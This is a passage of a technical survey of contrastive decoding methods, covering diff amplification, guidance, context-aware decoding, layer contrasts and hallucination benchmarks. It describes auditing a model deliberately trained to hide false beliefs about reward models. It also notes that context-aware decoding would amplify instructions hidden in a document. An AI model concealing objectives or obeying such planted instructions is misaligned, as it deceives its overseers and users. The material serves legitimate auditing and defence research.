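Fine-tuning can have effects that nobody intended, and some of them appear only occasionally. Standard tests often miss these, so users discover them after release. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes making them more frequent. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Its method, also known as logit diff amplification, adds the effect of tuning to the tuned model again:

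amplified logit(v) = tuned logit(v) + β × [tuned logit(v) − untuned logit(v)]

This has the same form as O'Brien and Lewis's softer score, with the untuned model replacing the amateur. It doesn't use a large model because the aim is to study the tuning itself.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of an insult at some point in a reply from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and hardly changes anything else. The ratio of tuned to untuned probability is 10. At β = 1 the insult's probability becomes about 1 in 100, and at β = 2 about 1 in 11. A tester who reads 100 replies from each would probably see no insults from the tuned model but about nine from the model amplified at β = 2.

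Anthropic has used logit diff amplification on a commercial model. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on the technique and another that compares the model's internal representations at different stages of training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes adversarial decoding, a related method that also amplifies the difference between the logits of a tuned model and its base.

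Amplification has a practical limit. A high β makes text incoherent, and a token that is still very unlikely after tuning may need a β beyond that point before it ever appears. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid the problem by not generating text at all. They run the tuned and untuned models on the same ordinary web pages and look for tokens that tuning has made more likely:

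1. Take the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits tuning raised the most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and keep the most frequent ones.

The method works because fine-tuning on a subject tends to raise the logits of related words even where they make no sense. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher logit than the untuned model does in a text about something else.

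Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. It found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin", a programming language, matched another.

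These tokens are only clues to the belief. A reader couldn't tell from "chocolate" that the belief concerns recipes, and matches such as "math" and "Tech" would mean little to someone who hadn't seen the list of beliefs. The tokens also depend on the choice of text. Words for colours, which relate to a belief about Spanish replies, came up when the texts were in Spanish or in several languages.

Any fixed set of texts or prompts can miss a behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* therefore describes AI agents that write their own prompts to search for differences between two models and to check the differences they find.

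### From amplified counts to normal rates

Finding a behaviour under amplification shows that the difference between the models can produce it, but not how often the tuned model produces it without amplification. In the example above, amplification at β = 2 raised the rate of an insult from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11. Another remark that tuning had made only twice as likely, from 1 in 80 to 1 in 40, would also end up at about 1 in 11, although the tuned model normally makes it 25 times as often as the insult.

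The problem is worse for whole replies, because amplification acts on every token and its effects build up. An early change can lead to text that the normal model would hardly ever write. At high strengths, the failure rate also levels off because it cannot exceed 100%.

Yet counting rare failures directly requires many replies. If 2,000 replies contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670, at the 95% confidence level. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) show in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* how to estimate the normal rate from amplified counts. Their main example is a Qwen3-8B model that they tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. It fails if it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information.

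In this case, tuning made the failure rarer, so amplification has to run in the opposite direction:

log p_β(v) = log p_before(v) + β × [log p_before(v) − log p_after(v)] − constant

"Before" and "after" refer to the tuning, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = −1 the formula gives the tuned model, at β = 0 it gives the untuned model, and higher values make the insecure code more common.

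Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a nearly straight line. In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri had already measured the rate at several strengths and extended the line to estimate the rate for the normal model. When Reichherzer and colleagues did this by hand with 4,096 replies, the estimates for both models were within a factor of about 2.5 of the rates counted directly, which had taken about 87 times as many replies. Reichherzer and colleagues attribute the close match partly to luck, because the line failed at slightly higher strengths.

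ALE has to check replies for failures at only one strength. It first generates a small number of unchecked replies at many strengths and measures how far each amplified model has moved from the model before tuning. This shows roughly where the failure rate starts to level off, and ALE picks a strength just below that point. It then generates 1,024 replies at that strength and has a program check them. In the main example, the strength was 4.5 and 124 replies (12%) failed.

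The line's slope comes from the failed replies themselves. For each one, ALE calculates how fast its log-probability rises with β:

slope of reply y = Σ_t [d(y_t) − average d at step t]

Here d is the contrast term, log p_before − log p_after, and the average covers all possible tokens, weighted by their amplified probabilities. The mean slope of the failed replies equals the slope of the log failure rate at that strength. The estimated rate at any lower strength is then:

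rate(β) = measured rate × exp[(β − measured strength) × mean slope]

If the mean slope were 1.5 (an invented value), a rate of 12% at strength 4.5 would imply a rate of about 1 in 7,000 before tuning (β = 0) and 1 in 32,000 after tuning (β = −1).

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Thirty-seven estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. The worst underestimate was about an eighth of the count, and the worst overestimate was five times the count. The estimates are precise enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but often not precise enough to show that a small change in training helped.

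They also tried reweighting, a standard statistical method that weights each failure found under amplification by the ratio of its normal probability to its amplified probability. It doesn't assume a straight line, and it was slightly more accurate when a failure could take only one form. But it can count only the kinds of failure that appear in the amplified replies, which can misrepresent how a model fails as well as how often. In one programming task, none of the faulty programs from the direct count appeared under amplification. Reweighting gave an estimate of about 1% of the true rate, while extending the line gave 1.3 times the true rate.

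ALE requires the full token probabilities of both models, and for a closed model usually only the developer has these. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on one 8B model with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Longer replies could be harder, since the amplified model has more chances to diverge from what the normal model would write.

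## Can one model supply both sides of the contrast?

Proxy-tuning and related methods need two or three models with the same vocabulary, and someone has to find or train them. A single model can also give two different predictions for the same token if it runs once as usual and once with something removed. Researchers have removed the prompt, a source document, the later layers and parts of the model's own reasoning. Both predictions then use the same vocabulary, and most of these methods need no training.

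### Removing the prompt

Classifier-free guidance comes from image generation, where models sometimes ignore part of a description. An earlier remedy used a separate classifier to push the image towards the description. The classifier-free version instead compares the model's own predictions with and without the description. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to text:

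score(v) = log p(v | no prompt) + γ × [log p(v | prompt) − log p(v | no prompt)]

Both predictions take in the text generated so far. At γ = 1 the no-prompt terms cancel, which leaves ordinary decoding. Substituting γ = 1 + β gives O'Brien and Lewis's softer score, with the unprompted model as the amateur:

score(v) = (1 + β) × log p(v | prompt) − β × log p(v | no prompt)

For the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", the contrast term favoured words about dragons and cathedrals, and counted against "1913" and "Queensland".

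At β = 0.5, guidance raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 73.6% to 81.3%. Google's far larger PaLM-540B had scored 77.9% without guidance. The test suits the method because the "no prompt" run received only the last token of the passage, so the subtraction penalised words that fit that token but not the whole passage.

Results on other tests were mixed. LLaMA-7B rose from 66.3% to 75.4% on a set of science questions, but all 15 models that Sanchez and colleagues tested got worse on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. All four LLaMA models also did worse on the TriviaQA quiz questions, with the 7B model falling from 56.0% to 52.7%. "Obvious blindness", the penalty on answers that both sides predict well, can't easily explain that loss, because a model given only one token of the question can't predict the answer.

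Guidance also makes the output less varied. On a set of 164 programming tasks, a 350-million-parameter code model solved 11.0% at the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at β = 0.1 and 8.6% at β = 1. The share it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 22.0% without guidance to 20.1% at β = 0.1 and 17.6% at β = 1. With guidance, the model no longer solved some hard tasks that it had occasionally solved without it.

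### The link to mutual information

Dividing the guidance score by 1 + β doesn't change the ranking of tokens:

log p(v | prompt) − λ log p(v | no prompt), where λ = β / (1 + β)

This is the maximum mutual information (MMI) score from the chatbot research of 2015, with a single token in place of a whole reply. The usual β of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of one third. As β grows, λ approaches 1, and at that full strength the score is the mutual information between the prompt and the token, given the earlier tokens:

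log [p(v | prompt, earlier tokens) / p(v | earlier tokens)]

Adding up these token scores over a whole reply T to a prompt S gives log p(T|S) − log p(T), the quantity the chatbot researchers started from. But MMI compares many candidate replies, while guidance usually selects one token at a time and so can miss the reply with the highest total.

By Bayes' theorem, the ratio p(T|S) / p(T) is proportional to p(S|T). The language model's own probabilities therefore measure how well the text matches the prompt, so no separate classifier is needed.

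### Removing a source document

Search assistants and summarisers put a document in the prompt, and models sometimes ignore it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times the country had won. LLaMA answered "Two", which was correct until 2022. Their method, context-aware decoding, keeps the question on both sides and removes only the document:

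score(v) = (1 + β) × logit(v | document, question) − β × logit(v | question)

Suppose the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.5 with the document and 0.8 without it, and gives "Three" 0.4 and 0.1. These numbers are invented. At β = 1:

- "Two": 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.8) = 0.31
- "Three": 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6

"Three" now has 84% of the probability that the two share.

The main test was NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in a document with a random name and counts the replacement as correct. At β = 1, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also rose from 23.8% to 34.0% with unaltered documents, so overriding what the model had memorised probably accounts for only part of the gain. FLAN-T5-XXL's score on the original questions, which it had been trained on, fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

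Context-aware decoding also improved summaries, where subtracting a small model had failed. With β at 0.5, LLaMA-30B's word overlap with reference summaries of news articles rose from 25.8 to 31.8, and a score for factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. Li and colleagues' small model was given the article, so it could predict many of the right words. Context-aware decoding probably did better because the model it subtracts doesn't have the article and can't predict many of them.

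Newer models gain much less. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B Instruct scored 50.6% on NQ-Swap with ordinary decoding and 49.4% with the contrast. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers by meaning instead of exact wording, the scores were 62.2% and 64.0%. Instruction tuning seems to provide most of the improvement that earlier models got from the contrast.

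### Changing the prompt

The subtracted side can also have a prompt. This negative prompt represents what the user doesn't want, and its predictions replace the no-prompt predictions in the guidance formula. Sanchez and colleagues tried this on GPT4All-J, an early open chatbot. They subtracted predictions made under its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), which asked for an "appropriate" response. The other prompt was the same except that it asked for, say, a "sad" response. Since the two prompts differ by a word or so, the subtraction cancels nearly everything except the effect of that difference, as it does with a matched expert and anti-expert.

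Volunteers compared guided and unguided replies. At a guidance strength of β = 2, the guided reply received 75% of votes for following the system prompt and 52% for relevance to the user's question, so the change of tone did not reduce relevance. Relevance fell at β = 3 and above. The 611 votes were spread over six strengths, or only about 100 for each.

Real products have longer and stricter system prompts. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, and found that each prompt contained about five checkable rules on average. In one of their test cases, the system prompt limits an assistant to writing sales emails, so the assistant should decline when the user requests an email asking Apple's chief executive for help cancelling a subscription.

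Mu and colleagues subtracted predictions made without the system prompt from those made with it, and applied a plausibility mask with α = 0.1. This guidance helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most of their tests, though they used the best-performing settings for each test, which overstates the benefit. It helped little or not at all on a set of games and security tasks with fixed rules. The benefit also mostly disappeared after they trained the model on pairs of good and bad replies with direct preference optimisation. That training already makes good replies more likely relative to bad ones, so decoding may have little to add.

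For safety, a natural pair is one prompt that asks for safe replies and another that asks for harmful ones. ROSE (2024), as Wang and colleagues describe it, contrasts carefully written prompts of this kind. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, learn the prompts instead, a method they call adversarial contrastive decoding. Each prompt is a sequence of vectors, tuned on 600 replies to 200 requests, half of them harmful. One learns to make the model refuse harmful requests and the other to make it comply, while both learn to keep answering harmless ones. The tuning takes a few minutes per model. The score is:

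score(v) = logit(v | safeguarding prompt) − λ × logit(v | adversarial prompt)

Zhang and colleagues recommend setting λ to 0.4 or 0.5, which gives the same token ranking as setting β to 0.67 or 1, respectively. They tested seven models on five sets of 100 harmful requests.

| Prompts | Harmless replies |
|---|---|
| Handwritten safe prompt, no contrast | 71.4% |
| Handwritten safe prompt minus no system prompt | 85.4% |
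| Handwritten safe prompt minus handwritten opposite | 84.4% |
| Learned safeguarding prompt minus learned adversarial prompt | 92.4% |

Subtracting the model's predictions under a handwritten opposite prompt worked no better than subtracting its predictions with no system prompt, which weakens the case for writing reversed prompts by hand. The safeguarding prompt matters more than the adversarial one. On one set of requests, an uncensored version of Llama 2 gave 95% harmless replies with both learned prompts, 68% without the adversarial prompt, and 15% without the safeguarding prompt. The last figure is so low because pushing the model away from compliance doesn't make it refuse unless refusal is already likely before the subtraction.

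The safety-trained chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, had almost no room to improve because 98% to 100% of their replies were already harmless. For three weaker models, quality on ordinary tasks hardly changed on average, but those tasks weren't designed to test whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Using earlier layers or a damaged copy

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a final step turns the last layer's vectors into logits. That step also works on the vectors from earlier layers, which gives a rougher prediction. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, subtract it from the finished one:

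score(v) = log p_final(v) − log p_early(v)

Only tokens that pass the plausibility mask (α = 0.1) are eligible. At each token, DoLa uses the layer, from a chosen range, whose prediction differs most from the final layer's.

The idea is that facts enter the prediction in the later layers. For the capital of Washington State, the probability of "Seattle" stayed about the same across the layers, while the probability of "Olympia", the correct answer, rose in the later ones. When LLaMA-7B named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing in the last few layers, while its predictions for "was", "the" and words copied from the question had settled by the middle layers.

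The table shows percentages before and after adding the contrast. The first three columns of scores are for open-ended answers to TruthfulQA, and the last is for GSM8K.

| LLaMA | True | Declined to answer | True and informative | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| 13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
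| 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

Chuang and colleagues emphasise the gain of 12 to 17 points in answers that are both true and informative. TruthfulQA counts declining to answer as true but uninformative, so a model can gain on this measure just by answering more often. That seems to explain much of the improvement in the two larger models. The 33B model had the biggest gain, yet its share of true answers fell. The two smaller models rarely declined to begin with, so their gains are better evidence that the contrast brings out facts.

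DoLa also did better than subtracting a smaller model's predictions in these tests, but the smaller model was the fully trained LLaMA-7B, which O'Brien and Lewis found to hurt performance when used as the amateur. The 65B model solved more GSM8K problems with their 1.5B amateur than with DoLa.

Another way to get an amateur is to damage a copy of the expert instead of stopping it early. *Distillation Contrastive Decoding* (2024) does this with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, or quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. The right amount of damage is hard to achieve. Quantization is usually designed to preserve a model's abilities, so the copy may be too close to the original to make a good amateur. Dropout does more damage, but the copy's errors may not resemble the original's. In the experiment on synthetic training data, one amateur made with dropout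 worsened the results.

Other methods weaken particular parts of the model. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, DeCoRe masks the attention components that retrieve information from the prompt. SCMoE works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and contrasts the predictions from a strong choice of subnetworks with those from a weak one.

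### Contrasting only at uncertain tokens

All the methods so far apply the contrast at every token, although a model writing out a solution is nearly certain of most of them. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, intervene only where it is unsure. They measure confidence from the k likeliest tokens:

confidence = −(1/k) × Σ_j log p_j

The average negative logarithm of the token probabilities is high when one token has almost all the probability, because the other tokens' probabilities are tiny and so have large negative logarithms. The average is low when several tokens are about equally likely.

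The reference prediction comes from the same model reading a defaced copy of its own reasoning:

1. As the model writes, the system compares each token's confidence with that of recent tokens.
2. In a second copy of the text, it replaces the most confident tokens with a meaningless placeholder.
3. When confidence drops below a threshold, the model also predicts the next token from the second copy.
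4. The system subtracts that prediction, using (1 + β) × normal logit − β × defaced logit. Everywhere else it decodes as usual.

Confident tokens tend to constrain what follows, so hiding them makes the model's prediction vaguer than hiding less confident ones. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts at four mathematics competitions, before and after adding the contrast.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
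|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.3 → 77.1 | 63.8 → 67.9 | 61.7 → 65.0 | 42.9 → 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 → 78.8 | 67.9 → 71.7 | 69.6 → 72.5 | 44.6 → 47.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.6 → 81.7 | 68.8 → 73.8 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 49.2 → 50.8 |

All 12 scores rose, which is more persuasive than the size of any one gain. The AIME 2025 results come from the best of four settings tried on that same test, and one of the four gave the 8B model no gain. Tang and colleagues reused the chosen settings on the other competitions, where the average gain was about 3 points. MTI, another method that intervenes only at uncertain tokens, did almost as well with the two larger models.

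It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the model's predictions on the defaced text. If those predictions were flat, subtracting them would only multiply the normal logits by 1 + β, which is the same as lowering the temperature at uncertain tokens. Comparisons with ordinary sampling and MTI can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of a lower temperature.

The method saves computation by skipping the subtraction at confident tokens and, on the AIME problems, by making Qwen3-8B's solutions substantially shorter, with fewer words such as "wait". Solution length hardly changed on HMMT and BRUMO. However, the model also has to process the defaced copy and store its intermediate results, which doubles the memory needed for those results. The method therefore uses less computation than sampling many solutions, but it uses less than ordinary decoding only if the shorter solutions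 save more than the second copy adds.

### What each contrast isolates

| Method | What the subtracted side lacks or changes | What the contrast term isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | The whole prompt | Everything the prompt makes more likely |
| Context-aware decoding | The document | The document's influence on the answer |
| Negative or opposite prompt | The wording of the instructions | The effect of the difference in wording |
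| DoLa | The later layers | Whatever those layers add, facts included |
| Degraded copy | Parts or precision of the network | Whatever the damage destroys |
| Thinking by Subtraction | The confident steps so far | The influence of those steps on an uncertain one |

The first three methods change the model's input but not its abilities. If the model makes a mistake for reasons unrelated to the input, the mistake is about equally likely with either input, so the contrast can't correct it.

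This fits an experiment in which O'Brien and Lewis built negative prompts for GSM8K out of wrong solutions written by LLaMA-7B. Subtracting the 65B model's predictions under such a prompt raised its score only from 51.0% to 52.0%, whereas subtracting the 1.5B model's predictions raised it to 56.8%, or to 54.7% if the 1.5B model was also given the negative prompt. The 65B model still solved 41.3% of the problems with this prompt, so the wrong solutions hadn't weakened it enough. A prompt can change a model's tone completely but removes little of its skill, so a weaker model makes a better amateur for reasoning.

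### When the prompt is wrong

The contrast term measures how much a prompt or document changes the prediction, and a false statement can change it as much as a true one. Tao and Agrawal tested this by attaching short passages to factual questions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct.

| Passage | Question only | With passage | Context-aware decoding |
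|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies an answer the model had got wrong | 3.0 | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| Restates the right answer | 58.4 | 77.6 | 60.4 |
| Misleads | 60.4 | 36.2 | 11.4 |

In one misleading case, the question was when the United States normalised relations with China. The model correctly answered 1 January 1979 until the prompt included a passage that mentioned an announcement in 1978. The contrast then amplified the passage's influence. The test is somewhat harsh because the prompt told the model to use only the passage, so an answer of "1978" is partly a result of following instructions.

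More surprisingly, the contrast also did harm when the passage was right. The model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor, Richard Harris, died. The passage named Michael Gambon, the correct answer. The model answered Gambon with ordinary decoding but Harris with the contrast. This looks like obvious blindness again, since the model could already name Gambon without the passage.

The contrast still lowered both scores when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers by meaning, from 89.6% to 75.6% with restated answers and from 51.3% to 32.5% with misleading passages.

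One remedy is to vary the strength of the contrast, β. AdaCAD lowers β when the predictions with and without the passage are similar. It scored 80.0% with restated answers and 31.4% with misleading passages. This recovers most of the loss caused by the contrast, but not the loss caused by the passage itself.

Tao and Agrawal go further by usually choosing between the predictions with and without the passage instead of combining them. If the two are similar and the prediction without the passage clearly favors one token, their system uses that prediction. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the passage, unless that prediction is nearly tied between two tokens, in which case it uses a contrast. The system used the contrast for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing it made almost no difference on a smaller set of questions.

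It is unclear how well this protects against misleading passages. The figure is 66.0% in the main results but 30.0% in a test of the system's thresholds, with the same model and settings. The lower figure would not be surprising, because a convincing falsehood makes the two predictions differ sharply, and the system then relies on the passage.

Attackers could exploit the same weakness by hiding instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. Sanchez and colleagues list such attacks among the risks they did not test. The danger depends on what the subtracted side leaves out. Context-aware decoding leaves out the document, so it would amplify any instruction hidden in the document. In Mu and colleagues' set-up, both sides include the user's message and the subtracted side omits only the system prompt, so guidance strengthens the developer's rules rather than the attack.

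## How much of the reported gain comes from the contrast itself?

Many contrastive methods both subtract a second set of predictions and apply a plausibility mask, which keeps the subtraction from promoting implausible tokens. The mask also makes sampling less random, which by itself raises accuracy on questions with one right answer. When these methods are compared with plain sampling, some of the measured gain therefore comes from the mask rather than the contrast.

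The best evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. Visual contrastive decoding aims to reduce object hallucination, in which a model reports things that are not in the picture. It adds random noise to the picture and has the model predict each next token from both the clean and the noisy version. It then subtracts the noisy predictions from the clean ones, on the theory that the noisy predictions reflect associations learned in training rather than what is in the picture.

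### What the mask does alone

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, describe a case in which LLaVA-1.5, an open image-and-text model, had to say whether a picture contained a mobile phone. The model gave the right answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers "No", while sampling answers "Yes" about one time in eleven. A mask with α = 0.1 sets the cut-off at 9.12%, which removes "Yes". Sampling then always gives the right answer without any subtraction.

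The mask doesn't always rule out one of the answers. If the split had been 90% to 10%, both would have passed. Yin and colleagues measured the overall effect on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The object is present in half of the questions. In the other half, the absent object is chosen at random, because it is common, or (in the "adversarial" set) because it often appears alongside things in the picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on two collections of photographs, COCO and GQA.

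| Questions | Sampling | Sampling, mask only | Sampling, mask and contrast | Greedy, no contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| COCO, popular | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| COCO, adversarial | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| GQA, random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| GQA, popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

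The contrast beats plain sampling every time, but it beats greedy decoding only once, by 0.7 points. The mask alone accounts for nearly all the gain on the two harder GQA sets and for less than half of it on the random COCO set. Yin and colleagues' summary that the mask explains almost everything is therefore too strong for some of their own results.

The subtraction can also make sampling less random without adding any information. At β = 1, subtracting completely flat predictions would have the same effect as halving the temperature. In the mobile phone example, halving the temperature would lower the probability of "Yes" from 8.8% to 0.9%, even without a mask.

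### A push towards "Yes"

Neither the mask nor a change of temperature can alter a greedy choice, because both leave the most likely token ranked first. Yin and colleagues therefore also compared the methods under greedy decoding, where visual contrastive decoding still changed the scores. They included two crude alternatives that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close.

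| Method | COCO random: correct | COCO random: "Yes" answers | GQA adversarial: correct | GQA adversarial: "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Added prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 80.5% | 55.9% |
| Close calls become "Yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

The correct answer is "Yes" for half of the questions. The contrast helped on the COCO questions, where the model said "No" too often, and hurt on the GQA questions, where it already said "Yes" too often. The rule for close calls also helped on COCO and hurt on GQA, and both effects were larger.

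Because half the objects are present, we can also calculate from these figures how often the model hallucinated an object. False "Yes" answers rose from about 2% to 8% of the questions about absent objects on COCO, and from about 23% to 35% on GQA. Accuracy on COCO improved only because the model also recognised more of the objects that were present.

The contrast moves answers towards "Yes" because it subtracts predictions made from noisy pictures, which lean towards "No". Noise was supposed to make the model report objects that weren't there, but it mostly hid real ones, and the share of "Yes" answers on COCO fell to 28.2%. In one picture, LLaVA wrongly counted four uncut fruits. As the noise increased, it counted three, then two, then none, and with the contrast it still said four.

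On tasks without such an imbalance, the contrast made results worse even under greedy decoding. The share of captions that mentioned a nonexistent object rose from 21.6% to 25.4%.

### Does the correction track hallucination?

A crude rule might match the contrast's score for a different reason. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked at the corrections themselves. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 COCO questions and examined its "Yes" answers, of which 3,453 were correct and 257 were hallucinations. A useful correction should push the hallucinated answers harder towards "No" than the correct ones.

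The AUC is the probability that it does so for a randomly chosen pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer. A coin toss would score 0.5. Visual contrastive decoding scored 0.523, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55. It pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "Yes". The test could detect a real effect, since an artificial correction designed to target absent objects scored 0.885.

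Two related methods scored higher. Instruction contrastive decoding, which subtracts predictions made under a misleading instruction, scored 0.639, but its corrections were tiny. Self-introspective decoding (SID), which subtracts predictions based only on the parts of the picture that the model attends to least, scored 0.691. However, it pushed both groups towards "Yes", by an average of 3.11 logits for the correct answers and 1.61 for the hallucinated ones.

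Bendre and colleagues then replaced the correction with a constant. Adding 0.84 to the logit of "Yes" on every question raised accuracy from 85.5% under greedy decoding to 86.9%, while visual contrastive decoding lowered it to 85.0%. They chose 0.84 because it worked best on these same questions, which biases the comparison in favor of the constant. For a fairer comparison, adding 1.23, the average of visual contrastive decoding's own corrections, to every question gave 86.5%. The variation in the corrections between questions therefore made the results worse, although only that variation could contain information about the picture.

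The mask has much the same effect on captions as before, even though captions have no "Yes" answer to favour. The table shows the percentage of 500 captions that mentioned at least one nonexistent object.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling, mask and visual contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling, mask and SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
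| Sampling, mask only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding made the fewest errors with every model. Adding the visual contrast to the mask made the captions worse by four to five points, which cancelled most or all of the mask's benefit. Bendre and colleagues also kept the mask but replaced the contrast term with random noise of the same average size and spread. LLaVA made an error in 51.4% of captions with noise matched to the visual contrast, and in 51.5% with noise matched to SID. The noise did better than the visual contrast and about as well as SID. With 500 captions, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

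Another of their arguments is weaker. They report that the contrast raised the logits of most hallucinated object words in the captions, but the model may have chosen those words partly because the contrast had raised them. Looking at the ten most likely candidates at each step largely avoids this problem. Among these, the visual contrast in LLaVA raised 53.3% of real objects and 49.7% of hallucinated ones. SID raised 58.7% of real objects and 38.8% of hallucinated ones, which is the intended pattern, but it was the only clear case among nine combinations of model and method.

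A contrast can affect how many objects a caption hallucinates without acting on any object word, by making the caption more descriptive. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five contrastive methods all made LLaVA's captions more descriptive. To test whether this affects hallucination, they had the model continue captions of 120 pictures from either a neutral opening or a more descriptive one that named no extra objects. Hallucinated objects appeared in 20.0% of the continuations after the neutral opening and 31.7% after the descriptive one.

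### When true and false objects compete

SID's corrections contain some information, since they favour real objects over imaginary ones. A yes-or-no question hides this preference because the general push towards "Yes" is larger. When two objects compete for the same place in an answer, any shared push cancels and only the preference affects the choice.

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark on this principle. Each of its 2,000 main questions shows a picture and lists five objects, only one of which is in the picture. They measured the contrast term for each object before applying any mask, then calculated a margin, which is the value for the present object minus the average for the four absent ones. A positive margin means the contrast favours the present object. They also tested AvisC, which subtracts predictions based only on the parts of the picture that attract unusually high attention.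 The results below are for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Method | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy, β = 1 | Accuracy, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Visual contrast | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The visual contrast also fails this test, while the other three methods favour the right object on most questions. AvisC and SID also had positive average margins in three other models, but the misleading instruction lowered accuracy in both versions of InstructBLIP, an older image model.

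A positive margin alone doesn't show that the subtracted predictions helped, though. If they were flat, the margin would equal the model's original preference for the right object, so it would be positive whenever the model already preferred that object. The contrast would again amount to a lower temperature. The accuracies in the table come from sampling at a temperature of 1, so part of the gain could come from less random sampling. Reduced randomness can't explain why SID and the visual contrast got worse at β = 3, so those two must have changed which object ranked first. At β = 1, SID corrected 288 wrong answers and made 81 right ones wrong.

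Chen and colleagues' results on POPE show why the baseline matters. Compared with ordinary sampling, AvisC raised correct "Yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered false "Yes" answers from 8.1% to 7.0%. In Bendre and colleagues' run on COCO questions of the same kind, greedy decoding from the same LLaVA model reached 76.7% and 5.7% without any contrast.

### Gains over greedy decoding in audio

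Experiments with sound recordings give stronger evidence that the contrast itself helps. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, used greedy decoding as their baseline throughout. In their most successful method, audio-aware decoding, the model predicts each token with and without the recording, and the program subtracts the second prediction with β = 1 and no mask. The table shows accuracy before and after adding the contrast on SAKURA, which tests recognition of animals, emotions, gender and languages, and on two tests of reasoning about sound.

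| Model | SAKURA | MMAU | MMAR |
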